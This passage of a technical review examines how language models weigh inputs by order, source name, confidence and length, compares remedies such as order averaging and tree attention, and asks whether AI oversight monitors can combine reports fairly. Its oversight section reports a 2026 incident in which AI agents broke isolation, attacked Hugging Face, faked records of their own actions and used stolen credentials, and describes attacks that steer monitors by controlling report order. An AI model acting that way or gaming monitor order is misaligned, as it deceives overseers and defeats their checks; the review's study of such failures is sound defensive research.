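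The number of agents on each side also matters. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), a model saw answers from seven peers, and the number who disagreed with a shared wrong answer varied. The smallest models adopted the wrong answer 27.8% of the time when no peer disagreed with it, 25.2% when two did and 3.5% when four did, a pattern that resembles majority voting. Large models adopted it 7.1% of the time with no dissent, and less often with each added dissenter.

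### Confidence and length

Confidence is harder to separate from quality, because confident agents are often right. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) found that confident agents tended to influence others more and to be more competent. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), accuracy rose from 74.2% at the lowest confidence level to 90.2% at the highest. Giving a confident report more weight can therefore be reasonable, but it becomes a salience effect when confident wording adds influence that the agent's record doesn't justify.

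In Mao and colleagues' benchmark, some risky subagents had instructions to use confident framing to obtain important work, while others followed the attack hidden in the task. The risk spread in 23.9% of tasks with the confident subagents and 29.2% with the others. This suggests that confident wording did not make the advice more dangerous, but the two groups also gave different advice, so the difference may not come from the wording.

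The evidence on length comes mainly from model judges, such as those that showed verbosity bias in the early MT-Bench study. The experiments on search and orchestration don't show whether orchestrators share that bias, because Xiao and Yu's documents were all short, with a median of 17 or 18 words, and Mao and colleagues did not vary report length. A direct test would place the same report in the same position with and without padding.

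Length can also matter even if the orchestrator doesn't prefer long reports. If a system has room for 10,000 tokens of past reports and one takes up 8,000, the rest have to share 2,000, so the system may cut them before the orchestrator reads them.

### Comparing the effects

The main results are easier to compare as shares of cases in which a model accepted a particular answer or piece of advice.

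| What changed | What the model accepted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong document first instead of right document first | Wrong candidate | Up 8 to 66 points in nine models |
| Exchanged names instead of real names | Risky subagent's advice | 56% to 71% |
| Labels shown instead of hidden | Peer's answer (Qwen-32B) | 51% to 80% |
| Three outlets instead of one, identical copies | False claim (Llama 3.2) | 0% to 71% |
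| Three outlets instead of one, identical copies | False claim (phi4) | 62% to 90% |

Position did not consistently matter more than names. The largest position effect was 66 points and the largest outlet-name effect was 71, in different models doing different tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax M2.5 were in both the search study and the orchestration study. Their position effects ranged from 33 to 66 points, while swapping names had an average effect of about 15 points across eight orchestrators. But the search agents faced two directly conflicting documents, while the orchestrators could draw on up to four reports and had to decide what to do.

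Comparisons within a single study are safer, but there are few and none includes position. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), the number of peers who committed to an answer affected a model's confidence more than authority labels did. Confidence fell by 2.93 points when no peer committed and by 0.33 when six did. Changing how many peers had an authority label changed the drop by at most 0.55 points.

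An experiment could directly compare the effects of order, names, length and stated confidence by giving one orchestrator the same reports and varying each factor separately. It would need both close calls and easy cases.

### Why shuffling does not remove a name

Shuffling reports changes their order but not the names attached to them. In an invented example, three reports deserve equal weight, but the model combining them doubles the weight of whichever comes first and also doubles the weight of report A because of its well-known name.

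| Place of report A | Weights of A and the other two | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4, 1, 1 | 67% |
| Second | 2, 2, 1 | 40% |
| Third | 2, 2, 1 | 40% |

A gets 49% of the weight on average across all orders. Without the preference for its name, it would average 33%, an equal share. Shuffling balances out the effect of position but not the effect of the name.

In orchestration, shuffling the reports may also come too late. If the orchestrator uses labels to choose which subagent to consult first, and then uses the first report to choose later tasks, shuffling the finished reports can't add the ones it never requested.

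## Which remedies work, and what they cost

Remedies for order effects include changing the order of the inputs, reading them several times, adjusting the output probabilities, retraining the model, altering its attention, and doing without a synthesizer. These remedies apply to parallel combination, where the inputs are finished before the synthesizer reads them. Hiding agents' names or telling a strong agent to be less agreeable addresses other problems.

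### Eight remedies on one model

The most thorough comparison is Liu and colleagues' study of decision models, which pick one option from a list without writing any text. The researchers first measured order effects in ten models: eight open models (1.7 to 27 billion parameters), TypeSafe AI's Jev and OpenAI's Decisions API. On MMLU-Pro, with up to ten options per question, worst-case accuracy was between 35.8% and 86.5% of average accuracy. Size helped only a little. Mammoth, with 27 billion parameters, lost about three points less than d3-nano, with 2.2 billion.

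More options made the problem worse. On CLINC150, which tests whether a model can work out what a user wants, the worst-case accuracy of OpenAI's system was 97.8% of its average accuracy with 4 options, but only 44.2% with 151. Part of this fall comes from the measure, because the researchers tested one order per option, and random errors lower worst-case accuracy more when there are more orders. A 1% chance of error in each order would reduce it to 96% over 4 orders and 22% over 151. The pairwise flip rate doesn't automatically rise with the number of orders, and it was 13.5% for OpenAI's system with 151 options. Mammoth was tested on the same number of orders and lost only 2.6 points, so the number of orders can't explain the differences between models.

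Errors also build up when each decision depends on the one before. On web tasks, Mammoth kept 88.8% of its average success at the first step and 53.8% by the fifth. Losing the same 11.2% at every step would leave 0.888⁵ ≈ 55%, so compounding explains the decline.

To compare remedies, Liu and colleagues trained their own 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 891,000 questions, with the correct answers spread evenly over the positions. The table gives average results on the three tests least like the training data. The last column is the median time per question on CLINC150, which has 151 options.

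| Remedy | What it does | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reads the options once | 59.5% | 47.1% | 41 ms |
| Prior correction (PriDe) | Divides out an average position preference | 59.6% | 45.5% | About the same |
| Temperature scaling | Rescales the probability at each position | 59.6% | 47.1% | About the same |
| Shuffled training | Trains twice on each question, in new orders | 58.7% | 46.9% | About the same |
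| Eight random orders | Averages the probabilities | 60.5% | 56.1% | 268 ms |
| All rotations | Averages the probabilities | 60.5% | 55.5% | 4,785 ms |
| Shortlist, then rotations | Averages over the plausible options only | 60.3% | 60.3% | 2,768 ms |
| Separate encoding | Processes each option without the question or the other options | 48.8% | 48.8% | 170 ms |
| Tree attention, no retraining | Stops the options from seeing one another | 58.6% | 58.6% | 44 ms |
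| Tree attention, retrained | The same, used in training as well | 59.0% | 59.0% | 44 ms |

Apart from separate encoding, the remedies barely changed average accuracy. They differed much more in worst-case accuracy and time.

### One random order

The remedy that requires the least computation is to shuffle the inputs once before the model reads them. Over many cases, this gives every source the same chance of appearing in each position. Shuffling nearly eliminated the gaps between groups in the tweet summaries that BART and PRIMERA wrote. But it does little for any single case. In the earlier example with three monitors, the model still misses the alarm two times in three after a single shuffle.

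Sorting the inputs by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, adds just as little overhead. Every arrival order then produces the same prompt, so a model run without randomness gives the same output each time. This property, called permutation invariance, makes the output stable but doesn't ensure that each input gets equal weight. If the monitor with the high report always sorts third, the synthesizer always arrives at 25% and the alarm never sounds.

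### Averaging over several orders

Order averaging runs the synthesizer on several orders of the same inputs and combines the results. Liusie, Fathullah and Gales (2024), in *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing*, define the full version for a question x with K options as

p̄(a | x) = (1 ÷ K!) × the sum of p(a | x, π) over all K! orders π

Running the model on every possible order of the inputs and combining the results gives exactly the same answer whatever the starting order, because the set of prompts is always the same. This can also improve accuracy. On four-option reading questions, it raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 61.2% to 68.3%. But it takes 2 runs for two inputs, 24 for four and more than 3.6 million for ten.

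Averaging over only some of the orders takes less computation. The result approaches the full average as the number of random orders grows, but a new draw of orders can still change the answer. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the gap between average and worst-case accuracy, averaged across all seven tests, fell from 10.4 points with one run to 7.0 with two random orders, 5.0 with four and 3.5 with eight.

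Using all K rotations of a list takes only K runs, but the result still depends on the starting order, because rotating ABC never produces ACB. On MMLU-Pro, rotations left a gap of 8.7 points, while eight random orders left 7.8.

Yuan and Yuan show that a better choice of orders costs nothing extra. They use Williams squares, a design from 1949. For four inputs, one such square is:

ABDC, BCAD, CDBA, DACB

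The four orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB put each input in each position once, as in a rotation. CDBA is also the reverse of ABDC, and DACB is the reverse of BCAD, so every input comes before every other one in exactly half of the orders. This cancels the circular preferences that rotation misses. When the number of inputs, K, is odd, the same balance takes 2K orders.

With six options, averaging Qwen3.8-27B's answers over six rotations left 13.5% of the variation due to order, while averaging over six Williams orders left 5.2%. A new starting order still changed 14.2% of the averaged answers with rotations and 9.7% with Williams orders. Accuracy rose from 64.0% with one run to 68.9% with rotations and 69.6% with Williams orders, so most of the gain came from averaging rather than from the choice of orders.

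Answers can also be stable because they repeat the same mistake. *Bits or permutations?* cites an earlier finding that averaging the results from an order and its reversal mainly lowers the flip rate, partly by producing the same wrong answer more consistently.

Another way to reduce the number of runs is to discard weak options first. In the shortlist method, the model scores each option on its own, keeps the plausible ones and averages over rotations of that shortlist. The scores and the shortlist's starting order don't depend on the original order of the options, so changing that order never changes the answer. But the method used 14 to 32 times as many tokens as a single run. With 151 options, it needed about 98 runs per question on average.

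### More runs only for difficult pairs

When a judge compares just two answers, most pairs need very few runs. Vardasbi and colleagues propose adaptive repetition:

1. Ask the judge for a verdict in both orders.
2. If one answer has more votes, stop and choose it.
3. If the votes are tied, ask again in both orders and add the new votes, up to 12 rounds.

This relies on the judge giving the same verdict all 12 times in at least one of the two orders, which it did for at least 93% of pairs in every combination of model and dataset. If its verdicts vary in one order, they will therefore usually be unanimous in the other, and the unanimous choice wins the vote.

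The method was as accurate as a fixed 24 calls but averaged only 3.1 to 9.4, depending on the model and task, or about 81% fewer overall. A second version uses the judge's stated confidence to stop earlier on pairs that look like permanent ties. It made 87% fewer calls but was slightly less accurate.

Most of the computation goes to close comparisons. Suppose a judge always picks A when A comes first, but picks it only 10% of the time when it comes second. The votes stay tied until the judge picks A from second place, which takes ten rounds on average if the number of rounds is unlimited. Vardasbi and colleagues tested only pairs, so the amount of computation saved may differ for longer lists.

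### Averaging can sound an alarm that voting silences

The way a system combines its runs can change the outcome. In the monitor example, where the alarm sounds at 28%, the three rotations give estimates of 40%, 25% and 25%. Their average is 30%, so the alarm sounds. But if each run votes on whether to sound the alarm, the result is two to one against.

With random orders, more runs make this difference larger. The table gives the chance that the alarm sounds, as it should.

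| Orders | Average the estimates | Vote on the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| One random order | 33% | 33% |
| Three random orders | 70% | 26% |
| Nine random orders | 86% | 14% |
| Three rotations | 100% | 0% |

Voting fails here because it ignores the size of each estimate. The run with the high report first gives an estimate 12 points above the threshold, while the other two give estimates only 3 points below it.

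Voting isn't always worse than averaging. If the high report were 60%, the fair result would be 26.7% and the alarm should stay silent. The rotations would give 35%, 22.5% and 22.5%, so both methods would reach the right decision. They also performed similarly in Liu and colleagues' tests. With eight random orders and 151 options, the gap between average and worst-case accuracy was 3.3 points with averaging and 3.7 with voting. But the models in those tests chose the most probable option, whereas an alarm with a low threshold may need to sound even when most runs fall below that threshold.

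Averaging requires probabilities or other numbers, which some commercial services don't provide. Liusie and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities by sampling many answers with the inputs in random orders, but this requires more calls to the model.

### Correcting for a measured preference

Calibration tries to remove position bias without repeated runs. PriDe, one such method, measures how much a model prefers each position on a small sample of questions, usually 5%. It runs each sampled question in K orders, so that the effects of content cancel out. For every other question, it divides the probability at each position by the measured preference:

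corrected probability of position k ∝ original probability ÷ preference for position k

Suppose a judge gives the first of two answers a probability of 55%, but the judge's measured preference for first place is 60%. Dividing each probability by the preference for that position gives 0.55 ÷ 0.60 = 0.92 for the first answer and 0.45 ÷ 0.40 = 1.13 for the second, so the second answer wins.

The method fails when the preference varies from question to question. If a judge favours the first answer on half the questions and the second on the other half, the measured preference is 50% for each and the correction does nothing. Vardasbi and colleagues found nearly this pattern in one model. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, PriDe widened the gap between average and worst-case accuracy from 10.4 points to 12.5. Most of the damage was on small tests, where the preference estimate was probably noisy.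 Temperature scaling, which they fitted to questions with known answers, made no difference.

Calibration can work when a model's bias toward one position is consistent. Liusie and colleagues tested a similar correction on FlanT5-11B, which picked the more coherent of two summaries. Accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.2%, close to the 68.9% from averaging both orders. But on the reading questions, the correction raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy by only 0.7 points, compared with 7.1 for averaging.

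Asking the model to ignore order takes even less compute, but there is little sign that it works. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Order Fairness*, added "please do not consider the order of text when answering" to prompts for Llama-3.2-3B. On five tests, accuracy and agreement across orders both changed by less than 0.4 points.

### Training on shuffled inputs

A model that sees each training question in several orders might learn that order doesn't matter. Liu and colleagues tested this by making several passes over the training data with a new order each time. The gap between average and worst-case accuracy narrowed only from 10.4 points to 9.8 after two passes and 9.5 after four. Four passes in one fixed order widened the gap to 14.2 points, so shuffling made it almost five points smaller than the same amount of unshuffled training did. The researchers suspect that overfitting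 to repeated questions cancelled most of this benefit.

Training for consistency across orders can also make a model less accurate. Chu and colleagues trained three small models on five tasks, using eight shuffled copies of each question. Compared with training on one copy, this raised agreement across orders in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and task, but lowered accuracy in 14, by as much as 15.6 points.

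They propose a form of reinforcement learning that takes both accuracy and stability into account. The model answers each question in eight orders, and each answer receives

advantage = α × (G − B) + (1 − α) × (R − G)

R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. G is the average of R over the eight orders of the same question, and B is the average over all questions in the batch. Training makes answers with a higher advantage more likely. The first part of the formula favours questions the model gets right in most orders, and the second favours right answers over wrong ones to the same question.

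Accuracy rose in all 15 combinations, and agreement across orders rose in 14, though nine of those 14 gains were under one point. The formula may work for a different reason from the one its designers give. They set α to 0.5, which cancels G and leaves half of R − B. The method then rewards right answers relative to the batch average, with no separate reward for stability. That may be enough, because a model that is right in every order is also stable. The formula still gives a reward when all eight answers to a question are right, whereas comparing those eight only with each other would give none.

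A model can also be trained to give order-averaged answers in a single run. Liusie and colleagues averaged a large model's answers over all orders and trained a much smaller model to reproduce the result. Trained models with 330 million parameters could outperform larger models that answered without averaging. Producing the training data takes K! runs per question, one for each order of the K inputs. The trained model only approximates the average, so its answers may still depend on the order.

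### Tree attention

Changing the model's attention can guarantee invariance in a single run. Tree attention makes three changes:

1. Every input starts at the same position number, directly after the shared instructions or question.
2. Each input's tokens can draw on the question and on earlier tokens of the same input, but not on the other inputs.
3. The tokens that come after all the inputs can draw on everything.

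The model then has no information about which input came first. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (2024) introduced this layout for existing language models under the name Set-Based Prompting.

Across Liu and colleagues' seven tests, adding tree attention without retraining lowered average accuracy from 67.9% to 66.8%. Retraining with tree attention restored it to 67.9%. Numerical rounding still occasionally changed an answer when two options were almost tied, but this affected at most 0.06% of pairs of orders. Each training step took about 1.2 times as long. Answering took almost no extra time with short texts, but the median time rose from 413 to 598 milliseconds with long ones.

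Other studies suggest that models should learn to use the new layout. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, found that training with Set-Based Prompting significantly improved accuracy on multiple-choice questions. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the layout to inputs that include images and adds training to recover any accuracy lost through the change.

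*Maya a1* (2026) reports a flip rate of 31.7% for the original model and 0% with a similar parallel layout on 82 five-option items. The layout may account for little of the drop, because an earlier version of Maya had already reduced the rate to 2.4%, or two items. On each of two other sets, one item still flipped with the layout, so a design described as parallel is not guaranteed to produce invariant output.

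These remedies require access to the model's internal computation, which users of commercial services usually lack. Tree attention is also designed for standard attention, so models with other designs need their own versions.

### PINE

Position-invariant inference, or PINE, lets the inputs see one another without giving any of them a fixed position. Wang and colleagues change the attention calculation as follows:

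1. Every document can draw on every other document, in both directions. Within a document, each token still draws only on earlier ones, so the order of the words keeps its meaning.
2. For each document, the model calculates how relevant the others are to it, using attention scores without position encodings.
3. It then assigns temporary positions. The document that is currently drawing on the others comes last, with the most relevant of the others closest to it.
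4. It repeats this in every layer and attention head, and does the same for the tokens that follow the documents.

None of these steps uses the order in which the documents arrived, and Wang and colleagues prove that the output doesn't depend on it. They divide each relevance score by the document's length. In early experiments without this step, a bias related to length replaced the position bias.

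PINE improved eight of nine models on a benchmark of paired answers. Llama 3 70B's accuracy rose from 76.0% to 77.4% overall, and from 78.9% to 87.6% on pairs that tested reasoning. When the inputs were documents, accuracy with PINE was 1.2 points above the ordinary model's average for 10 documents and 2.0 points below it for 20. PINE roughly doubled running time for two answers and increased it about eightfold for 20 documents, though Wang and colleagues had not optimized their program.

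Later tests were less favourable. Yuan and Yuan tried a variant on Gemma-4-31B and measured 63.4% accuracy, compared with 69.8% for an ordinary run. Their variant was not fully invariant when the options were labelled with letters. Chu and colleagues reported that PINE lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by 5 to 7 points on five tests. Agreement across orders was only 50% to 92%, but an invariant method without randomness should reach 100%. Randomness or an implementation flaw must have affected their test, so it is weak evidence against PINE itself, though it does suggest that the method is hard to apply correctly.

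### What is lost when inputs cannot see one another

Tree attention loses information that ordinary attention sometimes provides. In the bridge example, an ordinary model can include the warning about the faulty sensor in its representation of the 40-tonne limit if the warning comes first. With tree attention, the model can't do this in either order and has to connect the two while writing its answer.

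Blocking attention between the answers may matter little when a model chooses among short options, as Liu and colleagues' models did, but it seems to matter more when a judge compares long answers. Wang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on reasoning pairs in random order. It scored 65.3% with ordinary attention and 56.5% with an existing method that blocks attention between the answers and gives them the same positions. Since guessing would score 50%, the method removed more than half of the model's advantage over chance. PINE scored 73.4% on the same pairs. The model was not retrained for any of these layouts, and training might recover some of the loss.

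Separate encoding also hides the question from the options, which Liu and colleagues found especially harmful when the question contained a negation. On 205 such questions, accuracy was 44.4%, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model and 68.1% for tree attention. Asked which option is *not* an electromagnetic wave, the model chose X-rays instead of sound, probably because it matched the option to the topic without taking the word "not" into account.

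Tree attention therefore needs a more demanding test than these studies give it before it is used in a synthesizer that reads long, conflicting reports. Order averaging still lets the model compare inputs with one another, but it requires more runs.

### Replacing the synthesizer with a vote

If the inputs are finished answers, a vote can replace the synthesizer. Three votes for A and two for B give the same result in any order, and counting them requires no further model call. The system only needs a rule for ties that doesn't depend on which answer arrived first.

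The disadvantage of voting is that it ignores the reasoning behind each answer. On the hard maths problems in the *HEAVYSKILL* study, synthesized answers beat a vote among GPT-5's attempts by 12.5 points. Reordering the proposers' answers in the mixture-of-agents test made a much smaller difference, of up to three points. The two studies used different models and problems, but they suggest that replacing a good synthesizer with a vote can reduce accuracy more than the synthesizer's order effect does.

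For numerical reports, a fixed formula may be better than a vote. A plain average of the three monitors' estimates triggers the alarm whatever order the estimates come in. If each monitor instead voted on whether its own estimate reached the threshold, the vote would be two to one against the alarm.

### Free text

Because a system can't average two summaries the way it can average probabilities, remedies for free text divide the work into steps, some of which don't depend on order.

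Another option is to have a model list the claims in each source separately, then group matching claims and count how many sources make each one. Reading the sources separately stops one from affecting how the model reads another. Published tests of order effects do not seem to cover this method. Three copies of one report would count three times. For the bridge, the list would include the 40-tonne limit and the faulty sensor, but it might not show that one undermines the other. A model also has to turn the list into prose, and the order of the list could affect what it writes.

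Another option is to check the finished summary against each source. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) tested two ways of using GPT-4o to detect unsupported statements. It was 64.1% accurate when given all the sources at once, and 63.3% accurate when it checked every sentence against every source separately and kept the best match. Guessing would give 50%. Rearranging the sources changed the accuracy of the first method by as much as 7.8 points on one dataset, but it can't affect the second. Separate checking is therefore more stable and almost as accurate, though neither method is very reliable.

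These checks look for statements that the sources don't support. To find omissions, the system has to check whether each source's main points appear in the summary. It can then request a revision, but the model that revises the summary may again favour some sources over others.

A third option is to merge summaries in a tree. With eight documents, the model combines them in pairs, combines the four results in pairs, and then combines the last two. Each prompt is short, so no document sits in the middle of a long list. But each of the seven merges has a first and a second input, so order can still affect the result.

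The effect can build up across levels. Suppose every merge gives 60% of the weight to its first input and 40% to its second. After three levels, the first document has 0.6³ = 21.6% of the weight and the last has 0.4³ = 6.4%, when each should have 12.5%. Shuffling the inputs before each merge stops the system from consistently favouring the first document, but an individual summary can still be unbalanced.

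Wan and colleagues found that merging in a tree and updating one summary as the model read each new document both made summaries less faithful to their sources. Instructions to focus on particular positions in the input moderately improved faithfulness to those positions, but someone has to know which positions need help. The researchers also tried merging summaries from different input orders, although the model still has to read those summaries in some order. They report only limited improvements from their more complex methods.

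In other work, the effect of merging depended on the material. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) describes an earlier study in which merging helped with scientific papers but did harm in every other field the study covered. This may be because scientific papers have standard sections, which give the tree natural places to divide the text. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) adds source passages back in during merging. Keeping the intermediate summaries alongside these passages covered the sources more fully than using the passages alone, and fuller coverage seemed to make the final summary more faithful. The study did not test whether this reduced order effects.

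### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Guarantee | Cost | Tested setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random order | No source gains from position over many cases, but single answers can change | None | Tweet summaries |
| All K! orders, averaged | Exact invariance | K! runs | Multiple choice, pairs of summaries |
| Rotations, averaged | Equal use of every position, but no invariance | K runs | Multiple choice, judging |
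| Williams orders, averaged | Equal use of every position and every pairwise order, but no invariance | K runs, or 2K if K is odd | Multiple choice, judging |
| m random orders, averaged | Approaches invariance as m grows | m runs | Decision models |
| Adaptive repetition | None | About 2 to 9 calls on average | Pairs of answers or documents |
| Shortlist, then rotations | Exact invariance | 14 to 32 times the tokens | Decision models |
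| Correction for a measured preference | Removes only a preference shared by all questions | One run, plus a small sample to measure the preference | Multiple choice, pairs of summaries |
| Shuffled training or reinforcement learning | None | Extra training, then one run | Small models on questions, maths and classification |
| Training a student on averaged answers | None | K! runs per training question, then one run of the student | Multiple choice, pairs of summaries |
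| Tree attention | Exact invariance, apart from rounding | About one run, with access to the model's internals | Mostly short options |
| PINE | Exact invariance if implemented correctly | About 2 to 8 times the running time, with access to the model's internals | Pairs of answers, up to 20 documents |
| Vote among finished answers | Exact invariance | No synthesizer run, but reasons no longer count | Maths problems |
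| Extracting and counting claims | None for the final text | At least one run per source, plus the writing | No direct test of order effects |
| Checking against each source | The check ignores source order, but a revision may not | One check per sentence and source | Detecting unsupported statements in summaries |
| Merging in a tree | None | K − 1 merges when combining in pairs | Long summaries, which became less faithful |

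## Whether oversight can rely on a model to combine many inputs fairly

AI agents now produce far more text than the people overseeing them can read, so several oversight schemes have a synthesizer read it first. If that synthesizer has an order effect, a warning's place in the prompt can determine whether anyone acts on it.

### Four oversight schemes that contain a synthesizer

In *debate*, two models argue for different answers to a question, and a judge picks a winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this as a safety method in 2018. Liu and colleagues, who tested human judges on detective stories, explain that training on human ratings can reward answers that flatter or persuade people rather than true ones. In a debate, they say, each side gains by exposing flaws in the other's case, so a true answer should be easier to defend than a false one. The original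 proposal has a human judge, but a model could judge far more debates.

A fair judge would give a case the same chance of winning whether it was presented first or second. Repeating the debate with the order reversed can test this.

Suppose a judge sees a small advantage of 0.5 in the true side's case and gives a bonus of 1 to whichever side speaks first, on the scale used earlier for close calls. The true side then wins 82% of the debates where it speaks first and 38% of those where it speaks second. If a coin toss decides the order, the true side wins 60% overall, close to the 62% it would win without the bonus, so training still favours the truth on average. If the true side always spoke second, the false side would win 62% of the time and training would favour the false side. The coin toss does little for someone who needs a reliable answer from a single debate.

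In *monitoring*, several models or programs rate the same activity for risk, and a synthesizer merges their reports into one verdict. Some training systems merge several graders' scores in the same way. The order of these reports carries no information, so to be fair, a synthesizer should give each report the same effect in every position.

In *transcript review*, models read records of what many agents or users did and pass summaries to a person. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* how Anthropic does this to detect misuse of models that can operate a computer. Their system summarizes individual interactions and then summarizes the summaries, and they call the work early research with room to improve. Here, fair combination means that a serious finding is equally likely to reach the human reader wherever it appears among the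 records.

Public bodies can also use a model to summarize public input, such as thousands of comments on a policy. A comment's place on the list shouldn't affect how well the summary covers it. The summary should also mention important views that few people hold. Removing order effects doesn't ensure this, because a model can neglect rare views equally in every order.

### Equal treatment of positions, unequal weight for sources

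Voting theory has a precise version of this kind of fairness. In 1952, the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only voting rule that meets four conditions. One of them, now known as *anonymity*, requires the result to stay the same when voters exchange their votes:

f(v₁, v₂, …, v_n) = f(v_σ(1), v_σ(2), …, v_σ(n)) for every rearrangement σ

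The rule may count the votes but must ignore who cast them. Each report in a synthesizer's prompt has a source and a position, so the reports can be rearranged in two ways. Moving whole reports, with their sources' names attached, tests whether all positions are treated equally, which is called permutation invariance. Swapping the reports' contents while leaving the names in place tests whether all sources get equal weight.

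When the order of inputs carries no information, an input's position must not affect its weight in the combined result. Sources need equal weight only if they are equally reliable. Suppose monitor A has a much better record than B and C, and deserves half of the weight while they deserve a quarter each. If A reports a 70% risk and B and C each report 10%, the correct combined estimate is 40%.

A synthesizer that ignores reliability and gives half the weight to whichever report comes first will also arrive at 40% if A is first, so nobody could distinguish it from the synthesizer that uses reliability by testing that order alone. If A moves to last place, the result stays at 40% for the synthesizer that uses reliability and falls to 25% for the one that ignores it.

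Votes work the same way. If the monitors make independent errors, the earlier formula for weighting votes by accuracy gives a weight of 2.20 to a monitor that is right 90% of the time and 0.85 to one that is right 70% of the time. The more accurate monitor outweighs two of the less accurate ones combined. This rule violates May's anonymity condition but gives the same result whatever order the votes come in.

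Another of May's conditions, neutrality, requires a rule to treat the two options alike. An alarm usually shouldn't be neutral, because missing a real warning tends to be worse than checking a false one.

### How METR read the records of 1,200 agents

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a well-documented case of transcript review. METR evaluates AI models and their risks. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep isolated sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

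The investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed trees of further agents. Much of the work followed these steps:

1. For each of 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans, GPT-5.6 Sol went through every transcript one section at a time. It listed the most relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5.
2. An analysis agent read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest.
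3. The agent looked more closely at some of the transcripts, then wrote up its conclusions and the most noteworthy examples.
4. The investigators read many of these reports and checked selected passages themselves.

The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators did not have time to read much of the output of several searches.

An early search for deception missed that some agents had faked parts of the record of their own actions. The investigators discovered this in follow-up work, and a separate search for it led to at least 96 confirmed cases. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

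METR does not attribute these errors to order, and it describes no test in its methodology appendix in which agents read the same material in a different order. In the first step, the model judged each section separately, so the order of the transcripts could not affect its ratings. Order could have mattered later, when an analysis agent read many entries together and chose which to report, but nobody has measured whether it did.

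A small effect can grow over several levels of merging, as in the earlier tree example. Suppose a system merges 1,300 summaries ten at a time, which takes four levels. If each merge keeps a warning 90% of the time from a good position and 70% from a bad one, the warning reaches the final summary 66% of the time if its position is always good and 24% if it is always bad. Shuffling before every merge gives all warnings the same chance, but that chance is only 41% if good and bad positions are equally common.

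### How often the three monitors miss a warning

In the earlier example, three equally reliable monitors report risks of 70%, 10% and 10%, and an alarm should sound because their average is above the 28% threshold. It sounds only if the high report comes first, because the synthesizer gives the first report half the weight.

A system that lists monitors in a fixed order can miss the same monitor's warnings every time. Suppose the system always lists A first, only C watches network traffic, and an intruder leaves signs only in that traffic. If C reports 70%, the alarm does not go off, however many times this happens, because C would have to report 82% to trigger it alone.

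With one random order, the system misses the warning two times in three. But if C gives the same warning about ten separate incidents, the system has a 98% chance of catching at least one. Random order is much more useful against a problem that recurs than against one that happens only once.

A more cautious system could run the model on three independent random orders and raise an alarm if any run does. It would miss the warning in (⅔)³ = 8/27 of cases, or about 30%. Getting the miss rate below 1% would take 12 runs.

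The drawback is more false alarms. If the high report is 50% instead of 70%, the fair average is 23% and the alarm should not go off. But when the high report comes first, the synthesizer produces 30%, which is enough to trigger the alarm.

| Procedure | Misses the 70% warning | False alarm when the high report is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, high report first | 0% | 100% |
| Fixed order, high report second or third | 100% | 0% |
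| One random order | 67% | 33% |
| Three random orders, alarm if any run sounds it | 30% | 70% |
| Three random orders, average the estimates | 30% | 4% |
| Three rotations, alarm if any run sounds it | 0% | 100% |
| Three rotations, average the estimates | 0% | 0% |

If a system raises an alarm whenever any of three runs does, it catches 37 more of every 100 real warnings than it would with a single random order. It also raises 37 more false alarms in every 100 borderline cases. If there are 50 borderline cases for every real warning, that means 50 more false alarms for each extra warning caught. People who receive that many may start to ignore the alarms.

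Averaging the estimates from three random orders catches as many warnings as raising the alarm whenever any of the runs does, with far fewer false alarms. The any-run rule is therefore mainly useful when the synthesizer gives only a yes or a no. Rotations do best here because this synthesizer's only fault is that it gives extra weight to the first report.

### When a small average effect is acceptable

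Some uses can tolerate a small order effect. In a long, shuffled list of public comments, giving the first hundred double weight barely changes the overall balance. A two-point gap also matters little if the synthesizer makes other mistakes on 20% of cases. Working without AI may also be worse. METR considered a comparable investigation without AI assistance completely infeasible in the time available, although its investigators thought a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors.

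Averages are much less reassuring when the purpose is to catch rare events. Suppose one case in 1,000 is a real warning like C's, and order never changes the result in the other 999. Across the three rotations, the flip rate is two-thirds on the real warning but only 0.07% over the whole test. With a random order, the synthesizer misses two out of three real warnings, even though the overall flip rate makes it look almost perfectly stable.

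Order effects also give influence to anyone who can affect the order. *ChronosAttack* (Moafi and Vashagh, 2026) found that someone who controlled only the order of genuine reports could sometimes steer a model towards a chosen decision. METR believes that the agents in the Hugging Face incident deliberately made their messages appear ahead of other entries in a shared listing, though they seem to have done this to reach one another, not to mislead a monitor.

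The systems under review should therefore not control the order in which a synthesizer reads about them. A fixed order prevents this, but Moafi and Vashagh point out that what the model reads instead can also change the decision. C's silent warning is an example of how a fixed order can do harm even if nobody is trying to exploit it.

Whether an order effect is acceptable depends mostly on how much harm one wrong result can do. A slightly unbalanced summary of product reviews does little damage, but a monitor that must detect a single serious break-in needs good worst-case accuracy, regardless of its average accuracy.

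### Order bias in training rewards

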